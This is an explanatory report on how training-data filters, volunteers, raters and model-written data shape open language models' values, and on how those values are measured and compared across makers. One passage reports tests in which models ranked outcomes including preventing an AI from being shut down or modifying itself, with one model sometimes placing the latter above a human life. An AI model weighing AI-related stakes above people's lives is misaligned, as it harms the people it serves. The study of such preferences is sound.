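where training sets only the weights w and the constant b. Running it on the full dataset took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asking Llama to read every page would have cost far more.

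Llama's instructions therefore matter a great deal, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reprints them. Llama was told to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels" and to award points one at a time, for instance for introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The instructions don't name any country's curriculum. The team chose the school level to stop Llama from favouring technical pages, such as summaries of physics papers.

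The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the test pages. F1 combines the share of selected pages that deserved selection with the share of deserving pages that the classifier found. A page counted as deserving if Llama had rated it at least 3, so the score measures how closely the classifier agrees with Llama, and a teacher might disagree with both.

The cut-off of 3 removed more than 90% of the text, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens. A cut-off of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion (*GneissWeb*, 2025). Hugging Face chose 3 because it gave the best balance of benchmark results. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

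The filter increased the share of pages about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. The team also measured how well each test model predicted text from various sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia and academic papers. The ordinary FineWeb model was better on 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist posts, but also on Reddit and on tweets in African American English. Filtering for educational material evidently removes a lot of everyday language as well as a lot of abuse.

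*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that classifiers of this type help mainly by discarding bad text. It also finds that the pages they keep don't much resemble the good examples, so not all of them are like textbooks. The classifiers also respond to irrelevant features, such as a page's length.

Other developers have copied the recipe into other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the instructions and adds only the name of the page's language. A German team used a model from the French company Mistral to score pages, and the resulting classifier put 53% of their corpus in the lowest, non-educational band, according to *From Data to Device* (2026). *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic corpus for which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 100,000 pages. The developers of EngGPT2, which they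 present as "sovereign" AI, included FineWeb-Edu itself in their training data, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). These teams work in different countries and used three companies' models as judges, but they all used much the same criteria for what makes a page worth reading.

### Whose pages the filters remove

To find out whose pages such filters remove, researchers need to know who wrote each page. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about me" or "about us" page. They extracted the writer's interests, occupation and location from that page, paired it with a random page from the same site, and ran ten filters on the random pages. Some of the filters measure quality, and the others detect whether a page is in English. FineWeb uses two of the ten, a language detector called fastText and a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model.

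For filters that score pages, the researchers looked at two cases: removing the lowest-scoring tenth and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. If a filter treated all groups alike, each would lose 10% of its pages in the first case and keep 10% in the second. With a copy of the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents 23% in the first case, while news correspondents kept 38% and historians 34% in the second. That filter gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and articles popular on Reddit, so it is not surprising that people who write for a living do well. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also scored higher, though the relationship was small.

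Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to keep a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals', since organisations can pay for editors. Instead, every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Companies' pages are often short and full of product names, rather than written in paragraphs like blogs.

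The same preference for paragraphs may explain why so many religious writers' pages survived filtering. When only the top tenth of pages by fastText's English score remained, self-described Christians kept 32% of theirs and missionaries 31%. Atheists were among the groups that lost least under the Gopher rules. These filters favour people who write about their beliefs at length, and don't seem to favour either side of an argument about God.

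Geography also affected which pages were removed, especially by the filters that detect English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the East Asian sites were about products and equipment, but Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after the researchers allowed for topic and length. The detectors mistake names of people and places for another language, and they give lower scores to pages that include a translation. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

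The study tested each filter alone, but developers apply several in a row, and few would keep only the most English-looking tenth of pages. It also predates the spread of filters like FineWeb-Edu's, which are based on a language model's ratings of pages.

To filter offensive content from its C4 dataset, Google removed every page that contained a word from a crowdsourced list, mostly of sexual terms. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested that list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, because it has few words about them.

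Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. One was about a Black woman in the early 1970s "singing aggressively about sexual gratification". The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students might have kept a smaller share of a random sample. But a word list can't distinguish a history of pop music from pornography, which most harms people whose lives others describe with words on the list.

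### The people who scored the pictures

Open image models learned partly from images that a classifier had rated as attractive, much as FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates text for quality. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION, a German nonprofit, extracted 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions from Common Crawl. LAION's volunteers trained a linear classifier to predict how attractive an image is from the numbers that OpenAI's CLIP produces for it. The makers of Stable Diffusion then used images with high predicted scores in the later stages of its training.

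The classifier learned from human ratings. Many came from a website where amateur photographers enter contests and vote on each other's pictures. Others came from users of an AI art project on the chat service Discord, who had scored computer-generated images from 1 to 10. In *Models All the Way Down* (2024), Christo Buschek and Jer Thorp traced these sources and concluded that a very small group's taste had an outsized influence on which images count as beautiful. The hobbyists who later made adapters for Stable Diffusion started from a model that already reflected that taste.

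### Volunteers who write the answers

Most makers of the smaller datasets used after pretraining are in rich countries. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), Longpre, Singh and colleagues audited nearly 4,000 public datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. The datasets covered 608 languages and came from 659 organisations in 67 countries. But the balance between languages and between regions had not significantly improved since 2013, because new data in the most common languages kept pace with new data in the others. MIT Technology Review reported that over 90% of the audited datasets came from Europe and North America and fewer than 4% from Africa.

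Three large volunteer projects tried to bring in more people:

| Project | People | Countries | Human languages | What the volunteers made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Not published | 35 | Chat messages and rankings |
| BigScience | Over 1,000 | Over 70 | 46 | A text corpus and the model BLOOM |
| Aya | About 3,000 | 119 | 65 | Instructions and answers |

OpenAssistant had the most contributors of the three projects discussed here, and it is the only one with a published survey of them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers produced a dataset of 161,443 messages by completing more than 625,000 small tasks, such as writing a question, answering as the assistant or ranking other people's answers. The team announced a survey on the project's Discord channel and had 270 replies by the time of publication, from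 about 2% of the volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26, though their education and knowledge of AI varied widely. People who follow a project's chat channel are probably its keenest members, so the figures may describe those who did the most work better than everyone who signed up.

That would make them more relevant, because a few power users wrote a significant part of the dataset. Publicity also had a large effect. Spanish is the second most common language, ahead of many with more internet users, because well-known people in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project.

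Even so, the volunteers' own opinions had less influence than one might expect from their numbers. Under the project's guidelines, anyone playing the assistant was to give at least two common viewpoints when asked for an opinion, without presenting either as the assistant's own. Volunteers were not to rank replies by "personal beliefs", and replies had to respect the law of Germany, Britain, the United States and the volunteer's own country. Volunteers could suggest changes to the guidelines, but thousands of people following one rulebook will produce more uniform answers than they would without it. A more mixed group might well have written much the same dataset. In a small, very preliminary test, a model trained on the data seemed more politically balanced than ChatGPT, which was the purpose of the rule about two viewpoints.

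BigScience gave its volunteers more say. They formed working groups, chose sources in the languages they knew and helped write the licence for BLOOM. The project was set up to depart from the field's habits, but about 38% of its corpus still came from OSCAR, a version of Common Crawl. Its stated reason, quoted by Baack, was that leaving out crawled text would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

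Aya, started by the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, covered the most languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that fluent speakers wrote or corrected about 204,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The team also released a collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages, but software produced most of these by translating existing datasets or putting them into templates. A model trained on that collection may answer a Yoruba speaker in fluent Yoruba but reflect the assumptions of an English dataset.

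### Who rates the answers

The early open preference data came from very few people. In 2022, Anthropic published about 170,000 comparisons of two chatbot answers. Workers had picked the more helpful answer or, in conversations where they were trying to provoke the chatbot, the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that they hired workers based in the United States and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When a researcher first checked the work, about 20 people had supplied over 80% of the data. Many open models have since learned from these comparisons, and therefore from the intuitions of a small group of people.

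PRISM is the most deliberate attempt to broaden who rates model answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations. Each rating comes with the person's background and stated preferences, so a developer can see who liked an answer and decide how much weight to give different groups. But nearly all the conversations were in English, and the dataset is small for model training. A later dataset, Community Alignment, has more ratings from fewer countries.

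Users of free chatbot sites also supply preferences, and they are a less balanced group. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from the team behind Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations but is the language of about 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

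How developers combine ratings affects whose views survive. A common method, which OpenAssistant used, trains a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r. For each pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, training lowers

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. If the developers train on every individual rating, the average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, which means a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is modest because the raters were divided. OpenAssistant instead used a voting method to merge several people's rankings into one before training. The merged ranking records only that A beat B, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the comparison no longer reflects the 30% who preferred B. Ali and colleagues measured this disappearance of minority views when they trained on majority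 ratings.

### Answers and ratings written by models

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers soon began using AI models as cheaper raters. *UltraFeedback* (2023), by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, took about 64,000 prompts and collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Hugging Face used the scores to train Zephyr, a popular model built on Mistral's open base model.

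A closed lab's judgements can get into an open model when the lab's own model scores the training data. OpenAI paid people to rate answers, under instructions that it wrote, and trained GPT-4 on the results. GPT-4 applied that training when it scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and Zephyr was then trained to make high-scoring answers more probable. Anyone who fine-tunes Zephyr starts with some of those preferences but can't read OpenAI's instructions or ask its raters what they meant. A model trained on another model's output may also acquire traits that nobody can see in that text.

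GPT-4's influence on the ratings has limits. The UltraFeedback team wrote the scoring criteria, and on many of the prompts, such as requests for code or facts, people with very different values would agree about which answer is better. GPT-4's preferences matter most where the criteria are vague. For example, "helpful" is vague when the question is about leaving a marriage, so a developer in Jakarta who uses UltraFeedback gets GPT-4's idea of good advice on that question.

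Model-written data has become normal since OpenAssistant, which told its volunteers not to paste in ChatGPT's answers and banned people who did. The team searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", and labelled about 5% of the messages as synthetic. A year later Nvidia reported that models had generated over 98% of the data used to align its open Nemotron-4 340B, with only about 20,000 examples from people. Much of the synthetic data came from open models, including Nvidia's own, so such data need not come from a closed lab. Olmo 3's makers used both a closed model, GPT-4.1, and open ones, DeepSeek and Qwen.

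Models also write a growing share of pretraining data. Wilson and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4, for which models generated about 40% of some 10 trillion tokens. Developers who avoid synthetic data still get some from the web. Visokay and colleagues ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was rising by about eight percentage points a year.

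The increase was greatest on the small websites that make the archive diverse. AI had written or edited some of the text on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected domains, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected ones. A hairdresser who has a chatbot tidy up the salon's website still decides what it should say, so the page may keep its owner's views. But its wording comes from one of a few models, and quality filters select pages largely by their wording.

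### Unpaid work and small languages

Critics object that projects such as Aya and OpenAssistant get free labour from people who have no control over how their work is used. Sloane, Moss and colleagues make this argument more generally in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They want developers to recognise participation as work, and warn that inviting people to contribute can make a system look fair without giving them any power over it. Open release makes the problem worse, because anyone can use OpenAssistant's data for free, including companies that could have afforded to pay for it, and volunteers can't remove their messages from copies others have downloaded.

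The volunteers seem content. Over 95% of respondents to OpenAssistant's survey were glad to have contributed, though the survey may have missed people who regretted it, because they were less likely to be on the Discord channel. Payment doesn't guarantee good treatment. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya and found low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic material. A volunteer who writes recipes in Catalan for fun is in a better position than those workers. The objection is stronger on control, because neither the volunteer nor the Kenyan worker can decide which models use the data or how.

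Defenders reply, with good reason, that without volunteers, small languages wouldn't get into the models at all. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) shows that in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, at most 5% of the text from the Caribbean, Oceania or Middle Africa is in the region's own main languages other than English. No company is likely to pay for data in a language with 50,000 speakers. Even where web pages in such a language exist, developers can't use them until software recognises the language. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a test set for that software in 109 languages. Volunteers from Masakhane and SEACrowd, research networks for African and Southeast Asian languages, labelled web text for it, and Common Crawl offered them co-authorship of the paper. Co-authorship rewards researchers, but it wouldn't help a farmer whose village website is in the data.

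But machine translation put far more text into Aya's collection than people did, and it will cover more languages as models improve. The defenders' case is therefore stronger for values than for vocabulary, because translation can't supply what speakers of a language would have said themselves.

People can also participate without giving up control. Common Crawl now has an opt-out registry, which it is still refining (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*), but the registry can't remove pages from models already trained on them. The Māori broadcaster's licence gives communities more control, but it also prevents developers elsewhere from freely using the recordings, so most open models will learn Māori, and whatever views come with it, from other people's text.

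## How a model's values are measured

The people who write, filter and rate training data influence a model only as far as their choices affect its output. A model's expressed values are regular patterns in what it endorses, refuses, omits or favours, so a single answer about abortion is only anecdotal evidence of them. A pattern has to hold when the question is repeated or somewhat reworded. Most chat models will argue either side on request, so researchers usually study the default pattern, meaning what the model produces when nobody has told it which side to take.

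### Four different measurements

Claims about a model's values can rest on any of four kinds of evidence:

- its answers to opinion surveys, such as how justifiable it rates divorce;
- its choices in realistic tasks, such as what it advises an unhappy wife to do;
- its refusals and omissions, such as declining to discuss divorce or leaving out the case against it;
- its competence, meaning which languages and subjects it handles well.

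A model's lack of competence in a language can look like a difference in values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) cites a study of how well OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced different societies' values. GPT-4o's error rate was five times as high for languages with little digital text as for languages with plenty of it. A model that misjudges Yoruba speakers may have seen too little Yoruba. More text would remedy that, but a real slant would call for different preference data.

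Studies of models' values can easily leave out refusals. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models whether acts such as abortion can be justified. Five models refused some questions in all 20 attempts, so the team left them out of that analysis. Refusals provide no numbers to average, but always declining to judge abortion still expresses something about the issue.

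Survey answers and choices can also disagree. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, including security, tradition and benevolence. They then took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of the ten values. The models under test chose among four actions at a time, 15,000 times. If a model's questionnaire answers described its advice, the values it rated highly would also be the ones it chose most often. The correlation was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 Americans who took both tests, so people don't match their questionnaires very well either. (Each correlation covers only ten values, so the gap between models and people may mean nothing.)

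Asking a model to think first doesn't seem to close the gap between the values it states and the values it expresses. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found that the mismatch persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly about values. One reason may be that models asked about themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (scores of 0.35 versus 0.24).

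### From questionnaire to similarity score

Surveys remain the most common method, because they come with answers from thousands of people. The procedure that Haslett and colleagues used is typical of careful recent work:

1. Take questions that people in several countries have answered. The team used 36 statements from a questionnaire about moral intuitions and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981.
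2. Put each question to the model with an instruction to reply only with a number.
3. Repeat this 20 times, because a model's answers vary, and average the replies to each question.
4. Standardise the ratings, for the model and for each person.
5. Calculate how similar the two sets of ratings are.

Standardising replaces each rating x with z = (x − x̄) / s, where x̄ is the respondent's average rating and s is the standard deviation of their ratings. This removes a respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' ratings tend to be near the middle of the scale. On raw distance, models would therefore look closest to whichever country has moderate ratings. But standardising can also give identical scores to a model whose answers condemn everything and one whose answers tolerate everything, if both rank the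 items alike.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of standardised ratings, m for the model and p for the people:

cos(m, p) = Σ mᵢpᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²).

It runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. The invented ratings below, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), show how it works. Standardised values are in brackets.

| Item | Model | Population A | Population B |
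|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 (1.22) | 6 (0) | 7 (0.93) |
| Euthanasia | 5 (0) | 9 (1.22) | 2 (−1.39) |
| Hitting a child | 2 (−1.22) | 3 (−1.22) | 6 (0.46) |

With three standardised items, the bottom of the fraction is always 3. For population A, the top is 0 + 0 + 1.5, so the similarity is 0.50. For population B, the top is 1.13 + 0 − 0.57 and the similarity is 0.19, so the model looks closer to A.

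Now drop the question about hitting a child and keep the other standardised values. The similarity to A falls to 0, because the model and A no longer have any item on which both depart from their averages. The similarity to B rises to 1.13 / (1.22 × 1.67), or 0.55. The model now looks closer to B, though none of its answers has changed. (Standardising the two remaining items afresh would make the reversal even starker, with −1 for A and 1 for B.)

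Real surveys are longer, so their results depend less on any one question. Haslett and colleagues found that models resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones, and that this gap shrank by about a third when they removed the six statements about caring for others. No single World Values Survey question accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. But the choice of questions still matters, because a survey with more questions about family duty and fewer about sex could produce a different ranking of countries.

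### How the method developed

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set the template for measuring a model's values. They built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each option, rather than collecting repeated answers, then compared this distribution with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 groups within it.

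Their score respects the order of the options. For a question with N options, it is

1 − W / (N − 1),

averaged over all questions, where W is the average number of steps by which the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models were. One OpenAI model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, which no large group of people does on a contentious question.

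In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. By default, the one Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking it how a Russian would answer brought its answers closest to those of Russians, while asking in Russian did not. But asking how a Russian would answer sometimes produced a caricature. For example, the model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of actual Russians chose.

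Researchers have since applied the method to many more models. Of the 25 survey studies that Libovický lists, 16 included open ones.

### Answers that depend on the question

The most basic objection to multiple-choice tests is that they can create the opinions they are meant to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had prompted models to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, four OpenAI models gave only one valid answer in total. Many of the invalid answers from these and other models argued both sides.

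The team then asked two models to write something that took a clear stance, such as a blog post. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in its writing. A model from Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model ever did the reverse, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement, as questionnaires do with people. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

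Even the layout of the answer options can shift a model's answers by more than the variation between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts in the average answer were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A model could therefore appear closest to one country if a study lists "very important" first, and to another if the study lists it last.

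One paper re-examined a well-known finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. It also found a hierarchy of countries when the model had no neutral option, but when "no preference" was added, GPT-4o chose it every time. The hierarchy may still matter, because a program that ranks applications for aid may have no neutral option. But a result from one format is little evidence of what the model would choose in the other.

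The newest objection is that a model's answers can depend on the task it is doing when a question comes up. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models made some choices with no setting and others while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. One set of questions compared 15 countries, for example on which has "better vibes". For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, switching between two settings significantly changed the choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

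The other set covered 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or preventing an AI from being shut down. The broad order was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the details varied. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

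Asking the question with no setting gave a poor estimate of the average. It moved all five models' country rankings towards richer countries, and its results for the 50 outcomes were the second most unusual, after Reddit's. Most published surveys of models ask questions this way.

### Larger samples, open prompts and behaviour

Defenders of fixed-choice tests can point out that a model's broad political leaning often stays the same when the test or its wording changes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass because it makes large comparisons practical, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on many political tests. The experiments by Röttger and colleagues partly support this. Across ten wordings of the multiple-choice question, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, though they moved within it by more than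 the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

Some of the instability comes from asking the model each question too few times. Libovický found that the average difference from human answers stabilizes after about 100 samples, while most earlier studies used between one and ten. Taking only the model's most probable answer can be badly misleading. For one Mistral model that reasoned before answering, the mean squared difference from Americans' answers was 0.022 when its answers were sampled, about the same as between two Western countries. It was 0.188 when only the most probable answer was used, far more than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

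More samples can't correct a bias in the question, and a model can match people's average answers without matching how those answers correlate. Among people, wanting religion to play a larger role in society is weakly correlated with certain views about mothers and work. In the Mistral model whose average answers were closest to Americans', such answers were much more strongly correlated.

Open-ended prompts address the artificial format of surveys. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. A language model then sorted the replies on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical, with a separate category for refusals. The scale distinguishes a text that mentions the other side briefly from one that leaves it out, so it detects some omissions that a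 survey would miss.

The eight models, seven of them open, took the same position in at least half of their replies on more than 70% of issues. That position was often neutral, and half is a low threshold for consistency. Still, the prompts varied far more than those in the Political Compass experiments, so this is good evidence that models have some stable defaults. One weakness is that the model used to score the replies, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the models tested.

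Behavioural tests are less like surveys because they examine a model's advice or decisions. In the Reddit scenarios, rewording the instructions changed Huang and colleagues' results by only 2.5% on average, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire. But a stable test may still measure something other than a model's values. The average human profile in those scenarios had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' profile, even though individuals differed widely. Perhaps some of the ten values produce more sensible advice than others, and both people and models choose the sensible advice.

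Linking advice to a population's values is harder still. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared three closed models' advice on ten personal dilemmas with survey answers from ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist each reply was, and their ratings correlated at only 0.575. The comparison also required matching each dilemma to one survey question. Advice about an arranged marriage, for instance, was compared with attitudes to divorce, though someone can accept divorce and still favour arranged marriages.

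Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for clean air, because there is no true answer to check against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses one of their solutions, which is to test whether answers change when they should. For example, people should value a large nature reserve at least as highly as a smaller one inside it. If a model advises a household to pay more for the smaller reserve, it has made a mistake, and researchers shouldn't record that as a preference.

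### What a comparison of two open models needs

Openness makes it easier to check a comparison of two models' values about family life, because the tester can keep the exact files and anyone can rerun the test years later. The tester should use the original releases or compress both models in the same way, and give both the same instructions and sampling settings.

Researchers comparing the values of two models would need to use survey questions, requests for advice and ordinary writing tasks. They should count refusals as results. A few factual questions about family law and customs, asked in each language tested, would show whether a strange answer reflects ignorance rather than values. If a language model scores the replies, it should not come from the maker of either model being compared, and people should check a sample of its scores. Khan and colleagues also recommend publishing the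 plan in advance, which would stop a researcher from trying six formats and reporting only the one with the most striking result.

Researchers should ask both models every question in every format and setting, about 100 times each. A difference between the models is reliable if it keeps the same direction throughout. For example, one model might rate divorce between 5 and 7 depending on the format, and the other between 6 and 8. Although the ranges overlap, the second model might still be a point higher in every format, which would be a reliable difference. If reversing the options changes which model scores higher, the test hasn't found a difference in values. Dropping one question at a time would show whether the overall result depends on a single topic.

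With 200 questions, five settings and four formats, the test would collect 800,000 answers from the two models together, fewer than Trhlik and colleagues collected. The result would still apply only to the subjects, languages and settings tested.

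## Whether models from different makers express different values

Chinese and American makers supply most of the language models that other people build on, so the range of values in those models depends heavily on whether Chinese and American models differ. Models from both countries give much the same answers to everyday moral questions, such as whether divorce is acceptable. They differ a good deal on some political subjects, especially China.

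### Moral surveys

Haslett and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave two surveys to ten Chinese models, from companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), and to ten American models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The second was 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. They compared the models' ratings with those of 1,032 people on the first survey and 5,165 on the second, roughly half of them Chinese and half American.

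Every model was closer to the Americans. To find out how much the maker's country mattered, the team fitted an equation to the similarity scores:

similarity = b₀ + b₁P + b₂M + b₃PM.

On the World Values Survey questions, both American and Chinese models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. The gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. It is calculated as −(b₁ + b₃M), where M is 0.5 for a Chinese-made model and −0.5 for an American-made one. The respondent's country, P, is coded the same way. The coefficient on P, b₁, was −0.30, and the coefficient on P × M, b₃, was 0.03. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the maker's country made no detectable difference to the gap.

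The team compared Chinese respondents with the answers that models gave in Chinese, so English prompts don't explain this. In a further test, the team varied the language and told some models that they were Chinese or American. On the World Values Survey questions, using the respondents' language raised the similarity between their answers and the model's by 0.042, telling the model it shared their nationality raised it by 0.038, and using a model made in their country raised it by only 0.008.

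A few topics account for much of the gap on the second survey. The models and American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. If anything, Chinese-made models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American-made models did.

The models date from 2025 or earlier. Most of the Chinese ones have open weights, but the two Llamas are the only American ones that do, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a maker's country from the effect of open weights. The study left five models, two of them Chinese, out of its World Values Survey analysis because they refused questions. When the models were given a nationality, only three still refused, and the same questions set the models apart from Chinese respondents.

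On the Moral Foundations questionnaire, even the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's, so the models' closeness to Americans is partly a feature of the questionnaire. However, this difference in similarity was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. The study also had respondents from only two countries, so it can't show that the models' values are specifically American, and they might be even closer to those of Canadians or Swedes.

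The choice of questions matters even more. Haslett and colleagues used the 19 questions partly because some others, including questions about political regimes, had no answers from Chinese respondents. So the surveys cover personal morality and leave out much of the politics that Chinese and American companies would be most likely to disagree on.

### Ordinary requests

Models from different makers also respond similarly to ordinary writing requests. *Artificial Hivemind* compares 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, with each model answering each request 50 times. It measures similarity by using software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek V3 was almost as similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to Alibaba's Qwen-Max (0.82). When asked to advertise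 iPhone cases, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores are less striking than they look because, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out, any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even pairs of answers that the team selected for expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that the original study emphasised. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but neither team measured how similar people's answers would be. The comparison of DeepSeek with its American and Chinese rivals is more reliable, because a shared topic and format raise both scores.

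Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In the original team's data from 43 open models, 90.2% did. The open models were older and the request was worded slightly differently, but these results don't suggest that a large collection of open models produces more varied ideas. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

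*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tests values more directly than a metaphor about time does, with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers, mostly at Meta, had selected three of the answers to differ in values. For instance, a reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" might draw on the person's faith or be secular. Most of the sets contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression.

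People's choices were spread widely around the middle in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. The models' scores matched 41% of people's preferences by a generous count, which includes everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both scales.

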